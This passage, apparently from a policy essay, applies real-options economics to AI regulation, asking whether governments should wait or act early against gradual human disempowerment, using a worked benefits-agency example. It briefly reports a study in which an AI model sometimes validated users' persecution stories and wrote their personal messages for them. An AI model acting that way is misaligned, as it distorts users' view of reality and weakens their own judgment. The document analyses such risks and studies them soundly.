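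Cutting emissions also involves irreversible spending. Pindyck's 1998 paper describes a 1992 model by Charles Kolstad in which faster learning justifies lower emissions today, provided that none of the cost of cutting them is sunk. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning could justify either lower or higher emissions. Kolstad (1996), in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, used a model of economic growth to estimate the effects of gas accumulation and of sunk spending on pollution control. Gas accumulation had no significant effect on the best policy, so it gave no reason to act sooner, while sunk spending had a small effect that favoured delay.

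Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, reached the opposite conclusion and traced the disagreement partly to definitions. Kolstad had treated pollution-control equipment as irreversible if it wore out slowly. But durable equipment reduces the need to buy more, whether or not its owner can sell it. Narain and Fisher called equipment irreversible if its owner could not convert it back into money for other uses. Kolstad, like Ulph and Ulph, had also counted the stock of gas as irreversible if emissions could not fall below zero, even though the gas continued to decay. Narain and Fisher required a decay rate close to zero as well. They pointed out that the limit on negative emissions matters only if the government wants to reduce the stock drastically.

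Narain and Fisher also made the risk avoidable by letting the probability of a catastrophe rise with the stock of gas. Earlier models had fixed that probability, so a government could do nothing to lower it. When they kept the risk unavoidable but allowed learning, irreversible equipment raised consumption by less than 1% and reduced pollution control, while long-lasting gas justified more pollution control. When the risk was avoidable, the effect of irreversible equipment disappeared and the effect of long-lasting gas grew stronger.

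Four years later, Fisher and Narain (2002) reversed their earlier ranking in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk and Irreversibility*. They found that sunk equipment had a much stronger effect on the best level of investment today than either long-lasting gas or avoidable risk. Sunk equipment was still a reason to invest less now, and the other two were still reasons to invest more.

The difference in size probably comes from the structure of the models. The 1998 simulations run for 20 periods, which gives the gas a long time to accumulate and do damage, whereas the 2002 model has only two. The government in the 1998 model also learns how severe the damage will be only when a catastrophe occurs. It can't get good news before then, so it has less to gain from holding back investment to wait for it.

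The sizes also depend on how much irreversibility each comparison adds. In the 1998 simulations, the gas described as irreversible still decays by 30% each period, compared with 50% for reversible gas, and the owner of "irreversible" equipment can still convert it back at half its value. There is no common scale for comparing these two changes, so a claim that one irreversibility outweighs the other may reflect the modeller's choice of numbers.

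The climate dispute therefore gives no general answer for AI, but it is a reason to check the assumption in the structural risk example that the probability of harm stays at 0.2 while the government waits. If deployment itself raises that probability, the expected loss from waiting is larger. A rise to 0.25 over the five years would bring it to 0.25 × 60 = 15, and waiting would lose its advantage over acting today.

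### Rinehart's case against early AI laws

Rinehart treats the freedom to regulate later as a real option. Technology often develops faster than regulation, and Rinehart thinks the best response to this widening gap is often to wait and see where problems arise.

The argument is correct about the cost of acting but omits most of the cost of waiting. In Pindyck's main case, the advantage of waiting is $0.087 billion, but counting only the money saved would put it at $1.330 billion. In the structural risk example, too, most of the apparent advantage of waiting disappears once the calculation includes the locked-in harm and the higher cost of intervening late.

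Rinehart does offer a reason to think delay would do little damage, which is that governments can already respond. The US federal government alone has more than 500 regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI. Regulators can also use consumer protection law and order product recalls, and courts can draw on many earlier cases of algorithmic discrimination. If these powers are enough to contain the harm, the locked-in share will be small and waiting will be the better policy.

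Remedies such as appeals and product recalls seem best suited to harms with an identifiable victim or a faulty product. If an automated system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person might challenge the decision, and a regulator might order the agency to fix a biased system. But the structural concern is that the system works well and the agency's caseworkers leave, and a power to recall defective products does not help with that.

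Rinehart also writes that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". That can be true only if a government can still prevent much of the harm after detecting it. In the structural risk example, which assumes perfect detection, the government should still act today if delay would lock in more than 45% of the harm.

A legislature keeps part of the regulator's option if it can repeal a law and recover part of the cost, so the claim that a law uses up that option is also too strong.

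The objection to hurried legislation is stronger when the law would be badly designed. Rinehart is particularly worried about states passing poor laws to give companies certainty, and argues that any rules for speculative risks should be federal. But waiting also has a disadvantage. Rinehart acknowledges that companies see a regulator's freedom to act later as legal uncertainty, and that some of them support federal legislation to reduce it.

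### Whether disempowerment could be reversed

The choice between waiting and acting early depends largely on how much of the harm would become permanent during a delay. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible", partly because the societal systems that might correct one another could weaken together. The tobacco industry spent decades using its economic power to shape public policy and cultural attitudes, and companies that profit from automation could do the same.

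Human skills could also disappear before AI has fully replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make unnecessary. In the benefits agency, students might stop training as caseworkers once they expected the job to disappear. The shortage of caseworkers would then give the agency another reason to automate.

Revolt has been the last resort against an unresponsive state. It can succeed because even authoritarian governments need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or let the government fall. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove this check by allowing a state to predict unrest and stop it without relying on many people. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes the related argument that, in ordinary administration, disempowerment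 becomes irreversible once nobody can contest an institution's decisions. These arguments describe how a society could become locked in, but they are not evidence that this would happen.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts include only the feedback that worsens disempowerment. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier generations.

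Resistance could also come early. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social development caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives. If enough people expect to lose their jobs or their influence, they may change how governments and companies deploy AI while they still have the power to. That would keep the locked-in share low without any government planning it.

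Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger traditions of market regulation and worker protection than the United States, and the Chinese state has tighter control over companies. Countries that kept people in important roles could show others how to return people to those roles. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to work against such differences, because a state that relied on people for defence or economic planning could fall behind one that used AI.

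The historical cases offer only limited support for Jedlička. By Jedlička's own account, the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The protesters also lived in economies that needed their labour and under governments that needed human soldiers, conditions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. The caseworkers in the benefits agency could disrupt it by striking in the first year of automation, but after five years a strike by the few who remained might have no effect.

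Jedlička concedes much of this. A government that suppresses a revolt may emerge stronger, which could delay change for decades or settle a society's course permanently. Societies have often corrected themselves, but Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, judging the danger only from the societies that survived it. Control over AI could still be lost for good. The critique gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but much weaker reasons to expect resistance to succeed.

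Recent experience suggests that damaged democracies can recover, but only partly. *Democratic Frontsliding in the European Union* (2026) describes the recovery of liberal democracy in Poland as piecemeal after voters removed an illiberal government. The election did not by itself restore the country's institutions. Poland is a favourable case for reversal, because voters could still replace the government and people still staffed its institutions.

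The disagreement is large enough to change the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the harm would be locked in if nobody resisted. The loss from waiting would be 0.2 × (60 + 30) = 18, and the government should act today. Now suppose there is an even chance that a backlash would reduce the locked-in share to 20%. The average share is then 40%, the loss from waiting falls to 0.2 × (40 + 30) = 14, and the government should wait.

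That advantage of 1 is fragile because conflict also has costs. If strikes, unrest and repression cost society more than 5 units on average in the cases where the harm was real, acting today would again be better. A government that relies on public resistance to correct its mistakes should include these costs in its comparison.

### Early policies that fail or can be repealed

So far the cost of acting today has been entirely sunk. Pindyck also considers a government that can repeal the policy after ten years and recover part of the $2 billion. If it can recover 90%, acting today is better than waiting by $0.098 billion, whereas waiting was better by $0.087 billion when none of the cost could be recovered. Acting early then also gives the government an option, because it can repeal the policy if the damage proves small.

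If the government can recover less than 62.5% of the policy's cost, repeal is not worthwhile, because the resumed emissions would do more damage than the recovered money is worth. Acting today becomes the better choice only once the government can recover about 75%.

In the structural risk example, if the harm turns out not to be real, the government loses nothing by repealing the measure and can benefit from recovering a smaller share of its cost. If it recovers a quarter of the 15 units, it gets back 3.75 in four cases out of five, or 3 on average. This reduces the cost of acting today to 12, the same as waiting. If it can recover more than a quarter, it should act today.

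How much of a policy's cost can be recovered depends on the policy. Pindyck notes that a government can recover costs that it would otherwise have kept paying in future years. If a rule required caseworkers to decide every refusal, the agency could stop paying most of their wages once the rule ended. But it could not recover the wages it had already paid, and applicants could not recover the time they had spent waiting for slower decisions. An expiry date might make it easier to end the rule on time. If the rule also created jobs or powers that people wanted to defend, however, the government might never repeal it and would then recover nothing.

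Early measures can also fail. If the intervention works only 80% of the time, then in the other 20% of cases the government pays 15 and still suffers the full harm if it is real. This adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 to the average cost, so acting today costs 19, just under the 20 for never acting. Waiting costs 12 if the late intervention always works. The table shows the combined effect of reliability and recovery.

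| Share of cost recovered if the harm is unreal | Cost of acting today if the measure always works | Cost of acting today if it works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 19 |
| 25% | 12 | 16 |
| 50% | 9 | 13 |
| 75% | 6 | 10 |

With a measure that works 80% of the time, acting today would be the better choice only if the government could recover more than 58% of the cost.

This comparison favors waiting, because it assumes that five more years of experience would make the intervention fully reliable. If the late measure also worked only 80% of the time, waiting would cost 14.8, and the required recovery would fall to 35%. A government that acted early might also notice in time that its measure had failed and try again. If it could still buy a fully reliable late intervention, acting today would cost 17.4 instead of 19, even with no recovery.

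However, making a policy easy to repeal can make it less reliable. Pindyck expects companies and consumers to put off some investments if they think the government may repeal a policy. For Pindyck, this increases the recoverable share because they have spent less that they cannot get back. But a company that expects a rule on human oversight to disappear may hire as few people as possible in the meantime, which would make the rule cheaper to abandon but also less likely to work.

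An early policy can even worsen the harm it is meant to prevent. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state which regulates culture to protect people from AI-driven manipulation gains power over how citizens understand the world. Giving citizens more control over the state is also risky, because AI may already have influenced what they want. In these cases the irreversible losses include more than the price of the policy. In the example, a one-in-ten chance of the intervention causing lasting damage of 30 would add 3 to the cost of acting today, as much as the government would save by recovering a quarter of the price.

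## Whether time, testing or deployment produces the evidence

The structural risk example has so far assumed that after waiting five years, a government will know for certain whether the harm is real. If it might still not know, the expected loss from waiting is larger, because a government that sees no sign of harm will not intervene and may then suffer the full harm.

Suppose a real harm comes to light within the five years with probability *r*, and that there are no false alarms. If the government discovers the harm, it loses 60, as before. If it does not, it loses 100. The average cost of waiting is then:

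0.2 × (60*r* + 100(1 − *r*)) = 20 − 8*r*

The expected cost of waiting is 12 if discovery is certain and 20, the same as never acting, if there is no chance of discovery. Acting today costs 15, so waiting is better only if *r* is above 0.625. These numbers are illustrative, but any version of the example has a similar threshold. Whether a government can reach it depends on what produces the evidence. Economists have modelled four sources: the passage of time, deployment of the technology, limited trials and intervention itself.

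### Learning from the passage of time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A "disaster", the discovery that the new technology has many harmful uses, occurs with some probability. A sector already using the technology by then may be unable to switch back. Society chooses when each sector adopts, so waiting here means delaying deployment.

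If there is going to be a disaster, it arrives at a constant rate λ. The longer society goes without one, the less likely it is that one is coming. Writing μ for the probability that a disaster will ever happen, Bayes's rule gives:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The equation is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each quiet year multiplies the odds by e^(−λ). A prior of 0.2 means odds of 0.25. At an arrival rate λ of 0.1 a year, ten quiet years reduce the odds to 0.25 × e^(−1), or about 0.092, which is a probability of 0.084.

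Five years at the same rate would not justify waiting in the structural risk example. A real harm would have only a 39% chance of coming to light, so waiting would cost about 16.9 and the government should act today. Waiting becomes the better choice only if the arrival rate reaches about 0.2 a year, which means a real harm would take five years on average to come to light.

Acemoglu and Lensman derive a rule for when each sector should adopt. Let *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ be the output of a sector under the old and new technologies, growing at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ, and let *D* be the damage after a disaster for each unit of new output. The discount rate is ρ, and η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt when:

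*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ ÷ (ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*Q*ₙ ÷ (ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains by using the new technology now. The right side is the expected cost of getting stuck with it. The brackets contain the value of the old output that the sector would never produce again and the value of all future damage in excess of the new output. The rest of the right side is the current chance that a disaster arrives and traps the sector.

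In their numerical example, the prior probability of disaster is 0.2, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to count lesser harms as well. If there is a disaster, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

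A better technology may need to spread more slowly because the expected loss from getting stuck with it can exceed the extra output. In a sector where the damage would be twice the output, for example, the slower technology would raise output by 20% compared with the old one after 30 years without incident. The expected loss from getting stuck is about 18% of the old output, so the sector should adopt it. The faster technology would raise output by 72%, but the expected loss is about 120%, so the sector should hold back.

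Damage from a faster-growing technology counts for more. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, so damage grows faster when the technology does, and this growth partly offsets discounting. Damage from the slower technology loses 1.4% of its weight for each year into the future (the 4% discount rate minus 2.6% growth), and damage from the faster one loses only 0.2%. Damage that starts at the same level and continues forever therefore counts for seven times as much with the faster technology. A short delay also loses less when growth is faster, because most of the technology's benefits then lie in the distant future.

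The result is less general than it appears. Under the faster technology, the first sectors should adopt in about year 9 instead of year 18, and total adoption falls behind that under the slower technology only after about year 20. If the damage in a sector is smaller than its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The size of the effect also depends heavily on a discount rate barely above the growth rate, and few governments would use such a rate to decide how to staff a benefits agency.

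The weaker assumption for structural risk is that evidence arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman adopt it for simplicity and argue that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since a researcher can test whether an unreleased model writes working attack code. It is harder to see how anyone would discover, without deploying AI, what happens to a state that no longer needs caseworkers.

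### Learning from deployment

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Gans (2024) responds to Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper by changing this assumption. Gans compares "lab learning", which needs no adoption, with learning by doing, in which harm can be discovered only where people use AI.

The model has two periods. In the first, society chooses what share of possible AI uses to adopt. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share adopted, so adopting 30% gives a 30% chance. In the second period, society decides whether to continue.

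Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, the damage is 4 if AI is harmful, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt when the expected damage is less than the benefit. This means 4μ < 1, where μ is the probability that AI is harmful, so the limit for μ is 0.25.

Now suppose that adopting AI reveals whether it is safe and that society can reverse the adoption. Full adoption yields 1 − 4μ in the first period. Society continues only if AI is safe, which adds 0.9 × (1 − μ). The total is 1.9 − 4.9μ, which is positive if μ is below about 0.39. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign where this derivation gives a plus, which would put the limit at 0.61.) So if the prior μ is 0.3, society should adopt AI even though it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, because the knowledge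 is worth 0.63. Partial adoption is never better here, since any condition that justifies it also justifies full adoption.

If adoption is irreversible, a discovery comes too late for the share already adopted, though society can still hold back the rest. The total value of adopting a share *x* at first, and the remainder only if no harm appears, is:

(*x* + 0.9)(1 − 4μ) + 2.7μ*x*(1 − *x*)

The last term, the value of learning, is zero if society adopts nothing, because it learns nothing, and zero if it adopts everything, because there is nothing left to hold back. At a prior of 0.2, the best first step is to adopt about 69%, which is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for adopting nothing until the second period.

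With the same numbers, the best policy is very different under lab learning. If time alone had a 50% chance of revealing a real harm by the second period, society should adopt nothing at first, because early adoption would add risk without adding knowledge. The table shows the best first step at several priors.

| Prior probability of harm | Deployment teaches, reversible | Deployment teaches, irreversible | Time teaches, irreversible |
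|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.27 | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 45% in the third row may be surprising, because at that prior society expects to lose from every unit it adopts and cannot undo any of them. It accepts the loss for the information it gains from adopting. Above a prior of about 0.29, that information is no longer worth the loss. Gans puts the limit at 0.33 in the draft, where a quiet first period would no longer justify going further. But between 0.29 and 0.33 the partial step has a negative value, so adopting nothing is better.

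Real-world learning removes the reason to delay AI adoption only if adoption is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic society should hold some of it back, and a sufficiently pessimistic one should hold back all of it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by the journal Economic Policy, leaves out this condition when it concludes that real-world learning turns the precautionary argument "on its head" and leaves no reason to delay.

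Gans's assumption about evidence fits gradual disempowerment better than Acemoglu and Lensman's does. Gans points out that a laboratory can identify only the direct effects of AI, not those that appear once people adjust to it. A test might show that a new social media algorithm is harmless to each user but miss how it changes behaviour once everyone is using it. Similarly, a test of the benefits agency's system would measure its accuracy but not show students giving up on training as caseworkers.

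In the structural risk example, deployment continues while the government waits. This gives the government evidence, but it also locks in some of the harm and makes the rest more expensive to correct. Slowing deployment would reduce both the evidence and the damage. Suppose that full-speed automation is certain to reveal the harm after five years, with a locked-in share of 0.3 and a cost multiplier of 2, while half-speed automation has a 50% chance of revealing it, with a locked-in share of 0.15 and a multiplier of 1.5. At half speed, a government that discovers the harm loses 37.5 instead of 60, but half the time it misses the harm and loses 100. The average cost rises from 12 to 13.75, before counting the services that slower automation would have improved. A uniform slowdown can therefore be the worse policy if its main effect is to postpone the evidence.

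Evidence that a technology is harmful is also useless if there is no alternative to switch to. Gans therefore recommends that governments support several approaches to building AI, so that a safer one is available if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites the history of nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the choice of technology at the expense of safety. Investments that limit the damage are useful too, but they make learning by doing less valuable because less damage is at stake. With reversible adoption and a prior of 0.2, the information from full early adoption is worth 0.54 to society if the damage is 4, but only 0.18 if the damage is 2.

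### Learning from limited trials

In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the model, in which a trial covering 5% of uses has only a 5% chance of revealing the harm. Small experiments are a good policy only if they are more informative than their size suggests.

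Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for this. In their model a developer can release an AI system to everyone or first to a limited group, which they call beta testing. Two numbers determine how much a test reveals. One is κ, the number of users at which the test is certain to produce information. The other, α, is between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly a smaller test becomes useful:

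probability of information = (number of testers ÷ κ)^α

If α is 0.5, a test with a quarter of the necessary users has a 50% chance of producing information, and a test with 1% of them has a 10% chance. If κ is the whole population, the chance becomes proportional to the share of people using the system as α approaches 1, as in Gans's model.

The best size for a test depends on Λ, the expected later gain per person from making the release decision with better information, divided by the expected immediate harm, net of benefits, from adding one more tester. When α is 0.5 and the population is *N*, the best test covers a fraction (0.5 × Λ × *N* ÷ κ)² of the κ users, up to all of them.

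If a harm shows up reliably when 1% of the population uses the system, *N* ÷ κ is 100 and the harm is nearly always worth testing for. The regulator should test on the full 1% even if Λ is only 0.02. If the harm shows up reliably only when everyone uses the system, *N* ÷ κ is 1. If Λ is still 0.02, the best test would cover one person in 10,000 and have a 1% chance of producing information.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether a system needs a test, then approves or withdraws it based on the result. Unlike with a well-designed tax, the regulator doesn't need to know what developers privately believe about the risks. More than 50 financial regulators already run sandboxes, where companies try products on a limited number of customers, and American and German regulators do something similar with self-driving vehicles. Guerreiro and colleagues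 also cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 before any wider release.

Trials can improve the policy even when adoption is irreversible. In the numerical version of Gans's model, the best first step at a prior of 0.2 was 69% adoption. If the chance of discovery were the square root of the share adopted, so that adopting a quarter gave a 50% chance, the best first step would fall to 51%, because society could learn as much with less exposure.

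Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that testing has no value if release is irreversible, and that the regulator should then approve the systems it expects to be beneficial without testing them. But they reach this conclusion by giving the second period no weight, as though an irreversible test committed the whole population. In Gans's version, only the part of the population that has adopted is stuck, which is closer to the position of a government automating its agencies one at a time.

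Two features of structural risk make trials less informative than they are for a financial product. The first is that κ may be close to the whole population. If one region automates its benefits decisions, the government can measure errors, costs and how often officials overrule the system. But it can't observe a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work, because people in the rest of the country still pay taxes and staff the ministries.

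The second is timing. Guerreiro and colleagues recognise that the full consequences of AI may take time to emerge, but they model the short-run effect as the long-run effect plus a random error that averages zero, so an early test is as likely to exaggerate the harm as to understate it. With gradual disempowerment, early results would nearly always understate it. In the first year of automation, the agency still has experienced caseworkers who notice absurd decisions. A trial that ended then would measure the system at its best, and running it in more regions would not correct the bias.

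### Learning from intervention

A government can also learn by changing course. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012) argue that cutting emissions would help to settle whether human emissions cause global warming. They argue that people who want to delay cuts because they are unsure of the cause should therefore support them.

In Van Wijnbergen and Willems's model, warming either is proportional to emissions or follows a natural trend that emissions do not affect. At one level of emissions, which they call the confounding level, both hypotheses predict the same warming, so observing the warming does not show which is correct. They reason that anyone who still finds the evidence inconclusive must think that current emissions are close to this level.

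Changing emissions from that level makes the two hypotheses predict different amounts of warming. For illustration, suppose both predict 0.2 degrees of warming per decade at current emissions, and that random variation can add or subtract up to 0.2 degrees. If emissions halve, one hypothesis predicts 0.1 degrees and the other still predicts 0.2. The chance of settling the question in a decade is the gap between the predictions divided by the full range of the random variation, 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25%. Halving the random variation would raise that chance to 50%.

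Raising emissions by half would be just as informative. But nobody can remove the extra gas from the air if it proves harmful, whereas a country that cuts emissions needlessly can raise them again. Van Wijnbergen and Willems therefore recommend experimenting "in the safe direction". They point to acid rain in Norway, where people disputed in the 1960s whether human activity was making lakes and streams acidic. Governments cut sulphur emissions sharply anyway, acidity fell some years later, and little doubt remained about the cause.

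The model leaves out sunk costs, which arise if emissions cuts require equipment that has no other use. For this reason van Wijnbergen and Willems prefer a temporary carbon tax to rules that force companies to install particular equipment.

For structural AI risk, a comparable experiment would keep some agencies or regions free of AI delegation. Suppose citizens' influence over benefits policy is declining across the country. Automation might be the cause, or the finance ministry might have been tightening its control for decades. If every region automates at the same pace, both explanations predict the same decline everywhere, and more years of data will not distinguish them. If a few regions keep human caseworkers and influence falls only in the others, automation becomes the more likely explanation.

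In the structural risk example, suppose the comparison raises the chance that a real harm comes to light within five years from 39%, the figure for an arrival rate of 0.1, to 90%. The cost of waiting then falls from 16.9 to 12.8, and waiting is better than acting today if keeping the regions staffed costs less than 2.2. The reserved regions would also preserve some trained caseworkers, which could reduce the locked-in share, but this calculation leaves that out.

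The government would have to choose the regions at random. If regions could volunteer, those with the strongest unions or the most engaged citizens would probably keep their caseworkers, and those regions might have kept their influence anyway. The government would also have to resist pressure from people in the reserved regions, who could see that queues were shorter elsewhere.

A harder problem is that automation in one region may affect others. A region with human caseworkers is still subject to the national government and labour market. If AI weakened citizens' influence over the legislature, people in the reserved regions would lose influence too. Anyone comparing the regions would then see a decline everywhere and wrongly conclude that automation was not responsible. Whole countries would make better comparisons for effects on that scale, but there are few of them, and they differ in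 many other ways.

In Norway, the damage was also already visible before the cuts, so it was possible to observe whether they reversed it. A government that intervenes before any harm appears has no such trend to observe. If it requires human decisions everywhere and nothing goes wrong, the measure may have worked or may never have been needed. The earlier calculation about repealing a needless measure assumed that the government would learn it was needless. It might never learn this if the measure covers the whole country, but exempting a few regions would provide some evidence.

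### When nothing happens

Acemoglu and Lensman and Gans all assume that no news is good news, so that each period without visible harm makes AI look safer. Bayes's rule shows when this holds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(silence | harm) ÷ P(silence | no harm)

The absence of visible harm is reassuring only to the extent that a real danger would probably have caused some by now. This reasoning works well for sudden disasters. If there were a 10% chance each year of a major AI-enabled attack on power grids, ten years without one would be substantial evidence against the danger.

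A slow loss of influence might produce no visible event for a long time. Suppose the harm, if real, has no visible effects for 15 years and then comes to light at a rate of 0.1 a year. After ten quiet years, the probability that the harm is real is still 0.2, because no effects would have been visible by then either way. A government that used Acemoglu and Lensman's equation would put it at 0.084. If the harm were real, the government would then become less cautious after automation had been locking in the harm for ten years.

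During those years the available data could even look encouraging. A government should expect shorter queues and fewer errors whether automation is harmless or is slowly removing people's influence. In van Wijnbergen and Willems's terms, the data are confounded, so collecting more of them increases confidence without helping to distinguish the two cases. Finding indicators that could distinguish them is itself difficult.

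Evidence about AI also goes out of date. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a single technology whose danger is fixed from the start, so each year without a disaster is further evidence that it is safe. But ten years without a disaster from systems that draft letters are weak evidence about the safety of systems that decide appeals. If new capabilities kept renewing the risk, so that the probability of disaster stayed at 0.2, Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption rule would become much stricter. Adoption of the slower technology would begin in about year 37 instead of year 18 and would never pass 70% of sectors, while adoption of the faster one would never pass 10%.

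Guerreiro and colleagues are more cautious about inferring safety from an absence of evidence. In their model, beliefs don't change when a test produces no information. That seems the better default for structural risk, because a government learns very little just from noticing that no crisis has occurred. It can take some reassurance from finding no loss of human influence if it looked with a method capable of detecting one.

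In some cases, an absence of public disputes should cause concern. Healthy institutions produce some visible conflict, because people who have influence use it to complain, appeal and strike. Suppose, again for illustration, that a country where people retain their influence has a 40% chance of a major public dispute over automated decisions in any decade, while a country where they are losing it has a 10% chance, because fewer people are able to start one. A decade without a dispute then has a probability of 0.9 if the harm is real and 0.6 if it is not. Observing such a decade raises the odds of harm from 0.25 to 0.375, and its probability from 0.2 to 0.27, which is above the 0.25 at which the government in the structural risk example should stop waiting and act.

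## How clear the signs of disempowerment could become

A government that postpones intervention needs a way to recognise the harm if it comes. It would easily notice a disaster, but it would have to infer a gradual loss of influence from statistics that also change for many other reasons.

### Indicators of lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of disempowerment for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much of the widely consumed content people still create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI have become. The political indicators include the complexity of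 legislation, the role of AI in legal processes and security forces, and how effectively democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

Most of these indicators measure how much AI does, which is easier to count than how much influence people have lost. If AI systems drafted most of a country's laws, legislators might still control the content, or they might be approving texts they no longer understood. The number of AI-drafted laws would be the same in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question, and note that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against.

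In the benefits agency, an obvious indicator is how often caseworkers overrule the system. If that rate falls, the system may have become more accurate, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. The agency could find out which by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue. If caseworkers caught 90 out of 100 in the first year and only 40 in the third, oversight would have weakened, however accurate the system was. It is hard to think of an equally direct test for a legislature or a whole economy.

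Rising living standards could also hide disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people keep their wealth and purchasing power but have less and less say over what the economy does. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper on how an AI adviser could erode a person's power, shows why measures of welfare miss this. It argues that a measure of power should capture a person's ability to steer events and exclude good luck. One existing measure, called POWER, takes the best result a person could achieve for each of many possible goals and averages them. It gives a high score when rewards arrive whatever the person does, even though the person steers nothing. A citizen living on a generous share of AI profits could be in a similar position.

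### Conversations with AI assistants

Some of the first large-scale measurements of disempowerment concern individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for ones that risked distorting a user's view of reality, producing value judgments that were not authentically the user's own, or leading the user to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the rates were much higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. The assistant sometimes confirmed users' stories of persecution, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

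The prevalence of this risk rose over time. This could be because AI was gaining influence over what people believe and want, or because people were bringing more personal problems to the assistant. Comparing conversations on the same topic over several years would help separate the two explanations.

The study measures potential harm, so it doesn't show how many users lost control of their decisions. It also provides little evidence about institutions, since many people could rely on an assistant to write difficult messages and still be able to vote out a government. Its evidence of gradual disempowerment is mostly about culture, where Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will shape what people want before they try to influence anything else.

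### The falling share of employee pay

Economic statistics are much older and more complete. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits for US employees fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's goods and services. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

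Kulveit and colleagues would expect the share to fall, but the decline began long before modern AI. The share fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

The 50% mark has no special meaning either, because the level of labour's share depends on how it is defined. In the dataset Kulveit and colleagues use, labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics instead measures labour's share of income in nonfarm businesses. That share was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, a record low according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

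Labour's share of income is hard to measure, partly because a self-employed person's earnings are a mix of wages and profit. Tax changes have also encouraged many business owners to report as profit what used to count as pay. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist who blogs as econjared cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that this relabelling accounts for about a third of the decline in labour's share since 2000.

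Economists have many explanations for the rest. Grossman and Oberfield (2021), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, reviewed research that attributes the decline to technology, globalisation, the market power of large firms, weaker unions and changes in the workforce. They found that the published estimates together explain the decline "many times over". Some of the estimates must therefore be too large, and a new estimate of AI's contribution could easily be too large as well.

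The fall in the labour share since the pandemic may be partly cyclical. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, compares it with earlier business cycles. Before 2000, the labour share typically rose during a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion, and its path since 2020 looks similar so far. The post also finds that the decline happened within industries, and that almost none of it came from growth in industries that employ fewer people. It concludes that there is little evidence of a break with the past.

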